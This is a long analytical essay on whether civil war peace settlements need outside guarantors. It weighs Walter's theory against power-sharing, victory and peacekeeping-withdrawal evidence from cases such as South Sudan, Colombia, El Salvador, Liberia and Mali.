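In South Sudan in 2016, Riek Machar's soldiers and President Salva Kiir's army were based a short distance apart in the capital, Juba. A clash at a checkpoint that July grew into several days of heavy fighting. Machar fled, and Kiir replaced him as first vice president with one of Machar's former allies. About 12,000 United Nations peacekeepers were in the country, but they had not promised to enforce the peace agreement and did not stop the fighting. The simple version of the theory predicts that a settlement is safer when both sides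 can defend themselves. Both could in Juba, but there was no buffer between them and no outsider was ready to punish whoever attacked.

The parties tried again in September 2018. The new agreement created five vice-presidential posts, with Machar as first vice-president, and provided for a unified force of 83,000. The unity government took office only in February 2020, and the first soldiers of the unified force did not graduate until 2022. The leaders have repeatedly extended the transition, most recently postponing the first election from December 2024 to December 2026. As long as there was no election, the leaders kept their temporary posts, but they also still had reasons to keep separate forces.

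The government put Machar under house arrest in March 2025, after a militia it linked to him overran an army base in the north-east. In September it charged him with murder, treason and crimes against humanity, and Kiir suspended him from office. Uganda, a guarantor of the 2018 agreement, had by then sent troops to support Kiir. Johnson's theory correctly predicts that both South Sudanese agreements would be fragile, because their main political shares were temporary. But in 2025 the government removed its partner from power, which is closer to the betrayal Walter describes than to a rebel leader's pre-emptive return to war.

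### Does power-sharing keep old divisions alive?

Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild argued in 2005 that power-sharing may help to end a war but makes lasting peace and democracy harder to achieve. When posts are reserved for particular groups, politicians win them by appealing to their own group and have nothing to gain from building a party that represents several groups. Bosnia's 1995 settlement barred people outside the three main communities from the presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rule at the European Court of Human Rights, which found it discriminatory in 2009.

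Roeder and Rothchild also feared that assured shares of power would give group leaders the means to demand more. A party that controls ministries can paralyse the government, and a region with its own parliament can prepare to secede. David Lake and Rothchild argued that regional autonomy tends to be unstable in the long run, because the region either seeks independence or loses its powers to the central government. Both happened in Southern Sudan, where the government abolished the region's autonomy in 1983 and the region became independent in 2011, after another long war and another settlement.

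Roeder and Rothchild prefer to divide power among many institutions with different electorates, somewhat as the United States does, and to keep the government out of disputes between communities. Hoddie replies that no country emerging from civil war has adopted this system, so its effect is unknown. Former fighters are also unlikely to give up guaranteed posts for a chance to win elections. In the 1990s, Russia adopted checks on its president that soon became ineffective, as they might in any country with weak courts.

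Critics of group-based politics describe persuasively how Bosnia is governed, but Bosnia has not gone back to war. To show that power-sharing makes war more likely, they would need to compare it with the alternative for the same enemies, which in many cases was more fighting.

Another objection is that power-sharing deals may reward a few chosen rebel groups while leaving out radical movements or unarmed opposition parties (Mehler 2009, *Peace and Power Sharing in Africa*). Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler argued in 2005 that rewarding rebels encourages others to take up arms in the hope of a ministry. South Sudan's 2018 agreement left out the National Salvation Front, which refused to sign and kept fighting.

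Former allies can also come into conflict over their share of power. *Conflict among Former Allies after Civil War Settlement* examines four settlements, in Sudan (1972), Zimbabwe (1980), Chad (1987) and Lebanon (1989), and finds that the critical conflict after each one was between former allies. In southern Sudan, politicians from Equatoria feared domination by the larger Dinka group, and some supported dividing the region, which helped the government end the region's autonomy.

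Nilsson found in a 2008 article, *Partial Peace*, that agreements excluding some rebel groups were no less likely to keep the peace among the signatories. A partial deal may therefore be worth having even if the country as a whole stays at war.

### Do governments share power only when it suits them?

Governments choose whether to share power, so comparisons of power-sharing have much the same selection problem as comparisons of guarantees. Governments might bring in the most dangerous groups to keep them from fighting, which would make power-sharing look less effective than it is. Or they might keep dangerous groups out for fear of a coup, which would make it look more effective than it is.

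Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, combines both possibilities in one model. A government either excludes a rival group or offers it a share of power x. The group then accepts or fights. If it fights, it wins everything, worth 1, with probability p and pays a cost c. Because the government may later take the offer back, the group values it at only Ωx, where Ω runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (fully credible). The group accepts if

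Ωx ≥ p − c

Suppose that each side loses 0.2 by fighting and the share on offer is 0.4. Groups with less than a 20% chance of winning won't fight, so the government excludes them. If the offer is half credible, it is worth 0.2 to the group, and the government can prevent war by sharing power with groups whose chance of winning is between 20% and 40%. Stronger groups would fight whether or not they were included. If the offer is fully credible, the upper limit rises from 40% to 60%. So governments tend to exclude the weakest and strongest groups and share power with those in between.

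Wucherpfennig built this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to ethnic groups around the world. Governments did share power in anticipation of conflict, and power-sharing still reduced the risk of civil war. The correction depends on whether the model reasonably describes how governments decide, and the model leaves out much that matters in real negotiations, such as each side's uncertainty about the other's strength.

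An earlier study by Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman (2016) came closer to a natural experiment. It compared 167 ethnic groups in former British and French colonies at independence. The empires' different methods of rule affected which groups held power when the colonisers left, for reasons that had little to do with the risk of a later war. The study also found that including groups in government reduced conflict. But colonial rule could have affected later wars in other ways, such as through schools, roads or army recruitment.

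Both studies measure whether a group actually held executive power, often without a formal agreement and in countries that had not had a civil war. They are good evidence that inclusion can prevent wars, but they don't show that a clause in a settlement will bring about real inclusion, or that inclusion will still prevent war once two armies have fought each other.

Melani Cammett and Edmund Malesky (2012) used the electoral systems of neighbouring countries to predict which settlements would adopt proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes. This avoids relying on the parties' own choice, but neighbours also affect peace more directly, by sheltering rebels or sending refugees, so the method probably doesn't remove all of the bias.

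### Does it replace a guarantee or need one?

The individual cases give mixed support to the idea, suggested by Walter's 1997 data, that detailed power-sharing can make up for a weak guarantee.

Sudan's 1972 settlement is the best evidence that power-sharing can replace a guarantee. Soldiers overthrew its guarantor, the Ethiopian emperor, in 1974, but the peace lasted almost nine more years, while southerners still held half the places in the army's southern command. When the government ordered some of these southern troops to move north in 1983, a garrison at Bor mutinied, and its soldiers helped to start the new rebellion. Having southerners in the army had probably made it riskier for the government to break the settlement, but not risky enough to stop it. The discovery of oil in the south in the late 1970s had increased what the government could gain by breaking it.

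Lebanon's 1958 agreement is weaker evidence because the country already shared power among its religious communities. The agreement only set up a balanced cabinet, but an unwritten pact of 1943 had already divided the highest offices and parliamentary seats among those communities. The American troops left within about four months, and Lebanon avoided another civil war until 1975. The existing power-sharing may have done more than the troops to keep that peace.

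In 1976 a mostly Syrian Arab force backed an agreement in Lebanon that dealt only with military matters, and fighting soon returned. A 1989 accord, signed at Taif in Saudi Arabia, divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims, and that peace held, again with Syrian troops in the country. A strong outside force thus kept the peace only when the agreement included political terms. But power sharing may not fully explain the difference, because by 1990 Syria also faced fewer constraints and had defeated the accord's main opponent by force.

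Detailed power-sharing agreements have also failed for lack of a guarantor. Uganda's agreement of December 1985 divided the posts on the ruling military council and created a joint army. The parties asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force, but Britain and Canada declined, and neither side carried out the terms. The rebels took the capital the following month, though they may have been close enough to victory to do so even with a guarantor.

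Walter's 2002 book treats third-party guarantees and power-sharing as complements, because a guarantor protects the parties while they demobilise and power-sharing protects them in the first government after that. Wucherpfennig's model gives another reason they might work together. If an outsider makes an offer of power more credible (raising Ω), the same offer will satisfy stronger groups.

The two views can both be right, depending on what a settlement shares. Soldiers and defensible territory protect a group even when the government breaks its promises, so they can replace some of a guarantor's protection. Cabinet posts, reserved seats and revenue depend on the government's compliance, so they are worth more if someone will enforce them. The 2016 fighting in South Sudan suggests a limit to how far retained forces can replace a guarantor, since they may need outsiders to keep them apart.

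Testing whether guarantees and power-sharing substitute for or complement each other would require comparing settlements that have only a guarantee, only strong power-sharing, both, or neither. Where power-sharing is strong, a guarantee should help less if the two are substitutes and more if they are complements. Johnson and Fontana and colleagues include peacekeeping in their models, but in their published results they estimate its effect alongside that of power-sharing and don't test whether each depends on the other. Walter's six guaranteed settlements can't be used for this test either, because all of them are coded as successes.

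## Can peace last without a guarantor?

Some civil war settlements have lasted even though no outsider promised to enforce them, including those in El Salvador, Guatemala and South Africa in the 1990s. Colombia's government and its largest rebel group, the FARC, have also largely kept the peace with each other since 2016, although other armed groups there have grown. Rebels will therefore sometimes disarm without an outside enforcer, but outsiders observed, advised or paid for most of these settlements, and the rebels often had less to lose by disarming than Walter assumes. Peace can also last without a guarantor if one side wins the war. War has resumed less often after victories than after settlements, though waiting for a winner can easily take more lives than it saves.

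### Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970

Only two wars in Walter's 1997 data, those in Colombia and Yemen, ended in a lasting settlement without a guarantee. Walter argues that they confirm the rule, because the warring sides had no loyal armies of their own to disband. In Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties had been at war since 1948, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting and the national army largely stayed out. In Yemen, the royalist rebels had to bargain with tribal leaders for men before each large operation. Once the political leaders had agreed on terms, they could buy the support of the generals or the tribes. Neither side had to disarm while the other could still attack it.

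This explanation follows from the theory, because if the danger comes from disbanding armies, sides without armies should need no protection. Walter could therefore have predicted the exception, but the article's hypothesis predicts failure for any war without a guarantee. The published variables also do not include how the armies were organised. Walter says that these were the only two wars in which neither side could launch a surprise attack, but reports no coding of this for the other 39. A fair test would require people who did not know the outcomes to classify the armies in all 41 wars.

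Armies for hire may not make a settlement safer, since a side that wants to break the terms can hire them too. In Afghanistan in the 1990s, militia commanders changed sides repeatedly and the war went on.

A second prediction from the same reasoning failed. Separatist wars should be easier to settle because both sides keep their armies when a region secedes. Only one of the seven separatist wars in Walter's data ended in a settlement, and that one, Sudan's, created a regional government instead of a new state. Walter suggests that governments refuse to give up territory because doing so would invite other challengers. That may well be true, but it is another explanation added after the results were known.

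Both settlements had other advantages. Colombia's parties divided government posts equally and took turns in the presidency, which Walter agrees made them feel safer. Walter's 2002 book also describes a rival theory that leaders used to sharing power lose less by compromising, with Colombia's Conservatives as an example. Colombia was under military rule when the parties made their pact, so an armed force that belonged to neither party oversaw the return to civilian government. In Yemen, Egypt had withdrawn the troops it sent to support the republicans in 1967, and Saudi Arabia, which had paid for much of the royalist war effort, accepted the deal in 1970. Without Saudi money, the royalists would have struggled to resume the war.

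The Colombian parties kept their agreement, but some armed peasant communities had no part in it. The FARC grew out of these communities in 1964 and fought the state for the next half-century.

### Central America

Peceny and Stanley (2001) challenge Walter's theory more directly in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*. They argue that outsiders can end a civil war without threatening force, by promoting liberal democracy until the former enemies change their institutions and how they see themselves. Politicians who come to regard elections as the normal way to gain power no longer look for a chance to destroy their rivals, so nobody has to deter them.

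The evidence is a comparison of Nicaragua, El Salvador and Guatemala. Nicaragua had the strongest security guarantees and was the least stable afterwards. El Salvador, which settled in 1992, and Guatemala, which settled in 1996, had no forceful guarantees and were more stable.

The comparison is evidence against the claim that force is necessary, but much weaker evidence on whether force helps. Nicaragua's guarantee was modest, with 800 armed foreign soldiers, and outsiders may have offered it because the case was harder. Some former Contras took up arms again in the early 1990s, though not enough to restart the war, and Walter counts the settlement as a success. Guatemala's rebels had only about 3,000 fighters left by 1996, so they had little to gain by fighting on. In the earlier hypothetical example, rebels who get 30 from war refuse to disarm if they think the chance of betrayal is above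 37.5%. If war were worth only 10 to them, they would accept any chance up to 87.5%.

In El Salvador, the FMLN rebels were stronger. The 1992 settlement legalised the FMLN as a party, changed the army's size and duties, and created a civilian police force and an intelligence service outside the military, according to USIP's *El Salvador*. The rebels demobilised during an eleven-month ceasefire. They then lost the 1994 elections to the governing party, ARENA, according to Holidy and Stanley's *En la mejor de las circunstancias*, but did not go back to war.

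Outsiders were heavily involved in El Salvador even though none had promised to fight. The United Nations mission monitored the army, police, elections, courts and land reform, and often exceeded its mandate, according to *Getting to Peace in El Salvador*. The American Congress had withheld half of the government's military aid in 1990. Peceny and Stanley themselves write that local leaders adopted democratic norms in response to international "pressures and opportunities". At first, leaders who follow such norms to keep American aid behave the same way as leaders who believe in them.

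Observers can tell the two motives apart only once the pressure has eased. The United Nations mission left El Salvador in 1995, and in 2009 ARENA handed the presidency to the FMLN after losing an election. By then democratic competition had clearly taken hold. Later events fit Peceny and Stanley's account less well. El Salvador's ruling party abolished presidential term limits in 2025, and Nicaragua has become a dictatorship, but neither country has returned to civil war, so peace there no longer seems to depend on liberal institutions. Kurtenbach (2007), in *Why Is Liberal Peace-building So Difficult?*, also found that peace, democracy and development had not reinforced one another in the three countries, though social exclusion and crime had.

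### South Africa

South Africa's white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC) negotiated the end of apartheid without an outside enforcer. The United Nations sent about 2,000 observers for the April 1994 election, and British officers advised on merging the armed forces, but no state promised to punish either side for breaking the agreement. The interim constitution entitled any party with at least 5% of the seats to a place in the cabinet for up to five years.

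South Africa's settlement left neither side defenceless. The ANC's guerrillas joined a national army in which officers of the old regime still held most of the senior posts, and a general from the old army commanded it until 1998. White South Africans also owned most of the economy. The ANC's strength had always come mainly from popular support rather than its guerrillas. Most of the population backed it, and it could call strikes and protests that would make the country very hard to govern. A coup or a mass confiscation of property would have ruined whoever attempted it, so the settlement was close to what theorists call a self-enforcing agreement.

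The former ruling party left the cabinet in 1996, three years before its guaranteed share of posts was due to expire, and its supporters did not take up arms. The guarantee may have mattered more for reaching the settlement than for keeping it.

South Africa is an awkward test of Walter's theory because researchers disagree about whether it had a civil war. About 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and 1994, but much of the fighting was between supporters of the ANC and those of Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist party. The case is good evidence that a deeply divided country can change rulers without a guarantor, but weaker evidence about whether rebels who depend on their weapons can safely give them up.

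### Colombia and the FARC since 2016

Colombia's second settlement is a better test, because the FARC had an organised army and disbanded it. The FARC had more reason than most rebels to fear disbanding. During an earlier peace effort in 1985, it helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union, and gunmen, often with help from state agents, later killed thousands of the party's members.

*Colombia's lessons for peace* (Gómez-Suárez, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make peace with the FARC before secret talks began in 2010. Formal talks followed in 2012. Voters narrowly rejected the resulting accord in a referendum in October 2016, so the two sides rewrote it. According to Gómez-Suárez, the new version met 96% of the demands made by leaders of the campaign against the original. Congress ratified the new version that November.

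In 2017 Colombia's FARC fighters gathered in designated zones and handed nearly 9,000 weapons to unarmed United Nations observers, who certified the process and put the weapons out of use. Nobody had promised to defend the fighters afterwards. The accord gave their new party ten seats in Congress until July 2026, and its leaders got state bodyguards, some of them former guerrillas. They received no cabinet posts or share of the army.

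The FARC probably accepted this because it expected to gain little by fighting on. The army had reduced it to less than half its peak strength, and its leaders were ageing. They also knew that the United Nations and foreign donors would be watching the government.

More than 11,000 former members were still committed to civilian life in October 2026, according to Global Issues' *Colombia peace deal must endure as insecurity grows, Security Council hears* (2026). But 501 had been killed since the signing, nearly 4% of the 13,000 or so who had joined the process. Colombian prosecutors have linked most of the cases they have investigated to illegal armed groups, not to the army. In Walter's theory the government attacks the rebels once they are defenceless, whereas the Colombian state has mostly failed to protect them from others. A guarantor that threatened to punish the government would not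 have solved that problem, though foreign troops patrolling the most dangerous districts might have saved some lives.

The other armed groups have expanded quickly, from around 15,000 members in 2022 to 28,000 in 2026, according to government figures. After the FARC left its areas, these groups moved in before the state did, and they mainly seek territory and income from cocaine, illegal mining and extortion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Colombia’s Peace Deal Is Under Strain. Why Is Violence Rising?* The ombudsman's office has active security alerts about such groups in 36% of the country's municipalities. The groups' connection to the 2016 accord varies.

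| Armed group | Connection to the 2016 accord |
|---|---|
| Gulf Clan, the largest, with about 9,000 members | None; it is a criminal organisation with paramilitary roots |
| National Liberation Army | None; it is a separate rebel group that has held its own talks |
| Estado Mayor Central | FARC units that rejected the accord, joined by later recruits |
| Segunda Marquetalia | FARC leaders who signed the accord and took up arms again in 2019 |

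Only the last group clearly broke the agreement it had signed. It includes the FARC's chief negotiator, so the failure was not trivial, but most of the organisation did not follow him. The settlement can reasonably be called a success because it passes Walter's five-year test, or a failure because rural Colombians are not safe. Only Walter's test concerns whether two enemies can keep a promise to each other without an enforcer.

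The government has fulfilled much less of its part of the accord than the FARC has. By November 2025, it had fully carried out only about 36% of the accord's 578 provisions, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, the official monitor. Rural reform, which accounts for about 85% of the expected cost, is a particular concern. President Iván Duque, who governed from 2018 to 2022, opposed the accord and weakened its system of special courts and truth-seeking bodies. Gómez-Suárez notes that pressure from Britain and the European Union helped those institutions survive. The pressure also kept regional development plans moving, though slowly, in 170 municipalities. Land reform and the replacement of coca crops made very little progress.

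Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, has ended talks with the remaining armed groups and promised to defeat them, with more American help. His government is shifting its farm policy from redistributing land to raising output. The Security Council has removed rural reform from the United Nations mission's mandate. An analyst quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations says the new government insisted on the removal.

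These developments resemble Fearon's version of the commitment problem, in which a government makes concessions and withdraws them when its position improves. As the theory predicts, the FARC lost bargaining power when it disarmed, because it can no longer threaten war to demand land reform. But the government has not tried to destroy the group.

Colombia contradicts Walter's 1997 claim that rebels need an outsider willing to use force. It less clearly contradicts the 2002 version, which requires a third party to "enforce or verify" demobilisation and the combatants to share power in the first government after the war. The United Nations verified demobilisation, but the rebels' ten seats in Congress were a very small share of power. The broader theory fits more cases partly because it rules out fewer, since almost every settlement since the Cold War has had some outside observer.

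### The case for letting one side win

A victor needs no guarantor, because the loser no longer has an army. Licklider (1995) used 91 civil wars since 1945 to test whether victory therefore brings a more stable peace, and found evidence for this only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious ones. In those wars, victory was also more likely than a settlement to lead to genocide.

Luttwak (1999) argued that ceasefires imposed from outside prolong wars by letting exhausted armies rest and rearm. He claimed that the Arab–Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if the Security Council had not imposed two ceasefires, but that was mainly a war between states, and nobody can know how soon it would otherwise have ended. He also pointed to Krajina, a Serb-held region of Croatia where ceasefires repeatedly interrupted the fighting. That conflict ended in 1995 with a Croatian victory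 that drove out most of the region's Serbs. Luttwak's argument is mainly about pauses in fighting rather than settlements that disband the armies.

Toft provides the best-known figures, for wars between 1940 and 2000.

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that later resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

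Wars that ended in victory of either kind resumed in 12% of cases, compared with 22% for wars that ended in settlements. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. After controlling for deaths, the intensity of the fighting, identity and territory, Toft estimates a much larger and statistically significant gap of 28 percentage points. But she estimates five effects from only about 15 resumed wars, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of controls. Her comparison also groups guaranteed and unguaranteed settlements together. In Caplan and Hoeffler's data, settlements broke down more often than victories only when no United Nations mission followed.

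Toft also disputes the claim that settlements save lives. Wars that ended in settlement killed 1.7% of the population on average, compared with 0.9% for wars that ended in victory. However, wars that ended in settlement lasted more than 14 years on average, versus five and a half for those that ended in victory. Long wars kill more people and are more likely to end in negotiation, so these figures don't show that negotiating causes more deaths. The five wars that resumed after a settlement killed 1.5% of the population on average, slightly less than the average for all wars that ended in settlement.

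Toft's averages give a rough idea of how many lives would be lost by waiting for a winner. Wars that ended in settlement killed about 145,000 people each, or 10,000 a year. If a renewed war would be as deadly as the first, reducing the chance of one from 22% to 12% would save 14,500 lives on average. Another 17 months of fighting would kill as many. With the 28-point estimate, the added deaths would equal the lives saved after about four years. The parties to these wars had already fought for an average of 14 years without producing a winner. The calculation also leaves out any massacre after the victory.

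Outsiders' refusal to protect a losing side may also affect how long that side fights. Some scholars expect it to surrender sooner if it knows nobody will rescue it, but the Ibo rebels in Nigeria fought on because they expected to be killed if they surrendered.

Rebel victories did best in Toft's data. Toft argues that this is because winning rebels can both threaten and reward. Their army is strong enough to deter challenges, and they need popular support and foreign recognition, so they tend to govern less harshly than the regimes they replace. Uganda is the main example. After taking power in 1986, Yoweri Museveni's movement set up elected village councils, brought former rivals into the government and absorbed soldiers from the armies it had defeated. In 1986, income per person was 58% of its level at independence, and by 1997 it had risen to 80%.

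Museveni did not allow rival parties until 2005, and the Lord's Resistance Army fought his government in the north for about twenty years. If that rebellion doesn't count against Uganda's rebel victory because a different group fought it, the Gulf Clan's growth shouldn't count against Colombia's settlement either.

Toft also found that democracy improved in the first five years after a settlement but had fallen well below its starting level after twenty. After rebel victories, it slowly improved. These data end in 2002, and two-thirds of the settlements date from the 1990s, so the twenty-year result is based on a few early cases. Winning rebels also tended to replace the harshest regimes, so democracy had more room to improve.

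Toft's main proposal is to give settlements some of victory's advantages through security-sector reform, which rebuilds the army, police and intelligence services, rather than to let wars run their course. Most settlements promise fighters money and jobs but devote few resources to creating forces that could stop anyone who broke the terms. El Salvador's settlement was an exception. The war was largely about land and class, but most of the settlement's provisions dealt with the security forces, and Toft credits those provisions with making the peace last.

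Peceny and Stanley treat the same peace as evidence for democratic norms, while Toft treats it as evidence for reformed security forces. Toft did not test statistically whether settlements with such reforms last longer. If they do, a national army and police that neither side controls could eventually replace an outside guarantor. They would help less in the first months, when the danger is greatest. In El Salvador, the rebels had finished demobilising by December 1992, before the new police force began to deploy.

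## What happens when the guarantor leaves or weakens?

If a settlement depends on outside enforcement, war should become more likely once the enforcer leaves, unless the agreement has become self-enforcing by then. The record is mixed. War did not return to Sierra Leone or Liberia after large United Nations missions left. South Vietnam fell two years after the last American troops left, and Mali's government abandoned its settlement within weeks of the last peacekeepers' departure. Statistical studies disagree too, partly because outsiders tend to leave either when peace looks secure or when the host government has turned against them. The recent cuts to UN peacekeeping have more to do with money than with the wars, so they may eventually provide a fairer test of how an enforcer's departure affects peace.

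### When it should be safe to leave

In the earlier invented example, the government gets 55 by keeping the deal and 90 by betraying disarmed rebels, so only an expected punishment of at least 35 restrains it. That punishment disappears when the guarantor leaves. The deal then survives only if keeping it has become worth at least as much to the government as betrayal. Suppose former rebels now hold enough army posts to cut what the government would get from betrayal to 60, and years of trade and aid have raised the value of peace to 65. The government no longer gains by cheating, so the guarantor can leave.

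Walter similarly argued in 1997 that outside troops get the enemies through the transition, but that a settlement also needs a stable balance between the parties to last after the troops leave. The theory therefore predicts renewed war only where the troops leave before that balance exists.

If the guarantor announces an early departure, the settlement may fail before anyone has left. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and the rebels look ten years ahead. They expect protection for n years, worth 45 a year, and betrayal after that, worth 5 a year. Ten years of war would give them 300. They will disarm only if

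45n + 5(10 − n) ≥ 300, or n ≥ 6.25

A two-year guarantee would give the rebels just 130. So a short guarantee may not even persuade them to sign unless they expect the settlement to become self-enforcing.

### Vietnam and Laos after 1973

The Paris agreement of January 1973 gave the United States 60 days to remove its troops from South Vietnam, but left well over 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers there. President Richard Nixon had privately promised the South's president that America would respond with full force if the North broke the terms. In the summer of 1973, Congress banned American combat operations in Indochina. The ceasefire never really held, and the North won the war in April 1975. In Laos, the government and the communist Pathet Lao signed a ceasefire in February 1973 and formed a coalition the next year. The communists took full control in December 1975, after their allies had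 won in Vietnam and Cambodia.

Walter codes both settlements as unguaranteed because the outside power did not intend to keep its commitment beyond a certain date. This follows the article's rules, under which a promise without troops counts only if a leader makes it publicly during the talks. But the coding turns two failures that might have counted against guarantees into evidence for them.

| Coding of the 17 wars with talks | Success with a guarantee | Success without one | How often chance alone would give so strong an association |
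|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's own | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 | Once in 440 times |
| Vietnam and Laos as failed guarantees | 6 of 8 | 2 of 9 | Once in 18 times |
| Chad and Lebanon (1976) as failed guarantees too | 5 of 9 | 2 of 8 | Once in 3 times |

Under the harshest reasonable reading, shown in the last row, the association nearly disappears. Walter's treatment of Vietnam is easier to defend than her treatment of Chad, because the signatories in Vietnam knew when the Americans would leave. Still, researchers who count only guarantors who stay can't learn how often guarantees fail because the guarantor leaves.

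Neither case offers much evidence about the effect of removing a neutral enforcer, because American forces had fought for one side and their departure shifted the balance of the war. The Paris agreement also did not require either Vietnamese army to disarm, so the danger that Walter's theory describes can't explain the North's victory.

### What studies of closed missions find

Gledhill (2020) argues in *The Pieces Kept After Peace Is Kept* that, to learn whether peace operations have lasting effects, researchers need to examine what happens after they close. Meiske and Ruggeri did so in *What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?* for UN missions of more than 1,000 troops that were sent to conflicts within states after the Cold War and have since closed. The Challenges Forum (2023) counts 16 such missions. Meiske and Ruggeri estimated how conditions changed while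 each mission was present, in the year it left and over the following ten years.

Conflict declined during the missions and showed no statistically significant change in the year of withdrawal or the decade afterwards. This is the best evidence that peace can last after peacekeepers leave. But there were so few missions that a sizeable increase in risk could have gone undetected. Many of the countries also still had outside help after withdrawal. Of all UN operations that closed between 1947 and 2018, 42% had a successor run by the UN or another organisation.

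The political gains were less durable than the peace. Democracy, civil liberties and protection from state violence improved while the missions were there and declined after they left. If institutions that restrain the government help prevent civil war, as Gates and colleagues found, this decline could eventually endanger the peace.

Zeng examined smaller areas, dividing Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across. The main sample has 2,844 squares that saw deadly conflict or peacekeepers between 1994 and 2020. Of these, 436 hosted peacekeepers for one unbroken period, and Zeng compared them with other squares in the same country and year. Relative to the comparison squares, the chance of any deadly violence was 9 percentage points lower in the year peacekeepers arrived than in the year before. Ten years after they arrived, this relative drop was 21 points. The average yearly chance of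 deadly violence in squares that hosted peacekeepers was 19%.

The peacekeepers may not have caused the initial drop. The chance of violence had risen by 9 percentage points in the year before they came, and in their first year it only fell back to its earlier level. The larger falls in later years are harder to explain as a return to normal.

By contrast, deaths in the model that accounts for withdrawals were about 15% lower in the first year, though this could easily be chance, and significantly higher eight to ten years after the first deployment. In a simpler model that leaves out withdrawals, the later rise is 15% to 22%, and only the ninth year's figure is clearly different from zero. Most of the long-run increase came from fighting that involved a government, the kind that destroys settlements.

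Zeng links the rise in deaths to the peacekeepers' phased withdrawal, but counts years from their arrival. They stayed 5.9 years on average, so most had probably left by the eighth year, but deaths may have started to rise before they left or well after. Zeng also notes that conflict often influences the decision to withdraw. The main sample leaves out 80 squares where peacekeepers left and later returned, which probably include some of the worst withdrawals. Adding nearly all of them back did not change the overall pattern.

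*(UN-)Protected Elections* (2023) measures departures more directly. It covers regions of African countries that hosted peacekeeping missions between 2001 and 2017, and accounts for how violent each region was before troops left. Local troop cuts around elections did not lead to more electoral violence, but broader political violence spiked afterward. The authors had expected any harm to be brief, because local forces or the remaining peacekeepers would adapt.

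Researchers also disagree about what happens to the economy after peacekeepers leave. Zeng found that night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity, declined after they withdrew. *Do the Lights Stay On?*, by Deniz Cil, Hanne Fjelde and colleagues, finds that local growth is stronger where peacekeepers are deployed and that the gains last after they leave. If Cil and colleagues are right, missions may help make peace self-enforcing by giving people more to lose from war.

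In all of these studies, it is hard to tell whether withdrawal causes violence or results from it. Runge (2026), in *Leaving on a High Note?*, uses Angola to describe influence in both directions. Most UN troops left Angola in 1997, full-scale war returned in late 1998, and the Security Council let the remaining mission end in early 1999. A study that dated the exit to 1997 would record war following withdrawal, while dating it to 1999 would reverse the order.

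### Sierra Leone and Liberia

Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002, and the UN mission there, once the largest in the world, left in December 2005. According to Meiske and Ruggeri, the UN used specific benchmarks to decide when the mission could leave. The country has not returned to civil war, and in 2007 the governing party lost an election and gave up power.

By the time the peacekeepers left Sierra Leone, the settlement no longer faced a strong opponent. The main rebel group had disarmed, its leader had died in custody, and its party had won only about 2% of the vote in 2002. The country also still had some outside protection. Britain, which had intervened in 2000, kept military trainers there until 2013 and had indicated that it would send troops back if necessary. The case is therefore good evidence that a UN mission can leave safely, but weaker evidence that a settlement can last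 without a guarantor.

Liberia is more informative because peacekeepers left it twice. The first UN mission was a small group of observers working beside a much larger West African force. It ended in 1997 after Charles Taylor, the strongest warlord, won the presidency. Taylor refused to let the West African force rebuild the army and filled the security forces with his own fighters. By 1999 the country was at war again.

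Taylor went into exile in 2003, and a second UN mission arrived with about 15,000 troops. While it was there, the United States helped disband the old army and recruit a new one. The mission shrank over ten years, transferred responsibility for security to Liberian forces in 2016, and left in 2018. In 2023 President George Weah narrowly lost an election and conceded.

The contrast fits the idea that withdrawal is safe only once no faction controls the army, and it supports Toft's argument for rebuilding security forces. But Taylor's removal alone could explain much of the difference, and the neighbouring wars that had fed Liberia's had also ended. The mission's slow departure probably helped too. Meiske and Ruggeri cite research by John Gledhill and Sabrina Karim, who found that Liberians' sense of security after the mission left depended partly on whether other outsiders and Liberian institutions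 took over its work.

In Bosnia and Kosovo, the guarantors have never left. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026), in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, count 1,193 European Union troops in Bosnia, thirty years after its settlement. NATO has increased its force in Kosovo since tensions with Serbia rose in 2023. Nobody knows whether peace in either place would last without the troops.

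### Mali: which came first?

Mali's government and two coalitions of armed groups from the north signed a peace accord in 2015, and a UN mission was to support it. In 2020 the head of UN peacekeeping told the Security Council that carrying out the accord was the only path to stability, Scoop reported. The mission has since left and the accord has collapsed. The order of events helps show whether the mission's exit caused the collapse.

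| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2020 and May 2021 | Soldiers seize power in two coups |
| Late 2021 | Russian mercenaries begin to arrive |
| August 2022 | The last French troops leave |
| December 2022 | The former rebels suspend their part in the accord |
| June 2023 | The government tells the UN mission to leave |
| August 2023 | Fighting breaks out as peacekeepers hand over a base at Ber |
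| November 2023 | The army captures Kidal, the former rebels' stronghold, two weeks after peacekeepers left it |
| December 2023 | The mission closes |
| January 2024 | The government formally ends the accord |

The accord was failing well before the mission left. The International Peace Institute (2024) attributes the loss of consent to the two coups, lack of support from the authorities and growing insecurity. After the coups, the new rulers increasingly obstructed the peacekeepers, according to ReliefWeb. A workshop report quoted in ADF's *Report Examines Shortcomings of U.N. Mission in Mali* (2024) concludes that the government seemed to put sovereignty and state authority above the northern peace process.

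The UN's own study reaches a similar conclusion. According to the UN's summary, *A peace that was not enough*, the mission kept dialogue going and helped reduce fighting between northern armed groups, but changing conditions in its final years contributed to its closure. David Haeri, a senior peacekeeping official, said that peacekeeping "can support a political process, but it cannot replace one". The UN has an interest in blaming events outside its control, but the dates in this case support its account.

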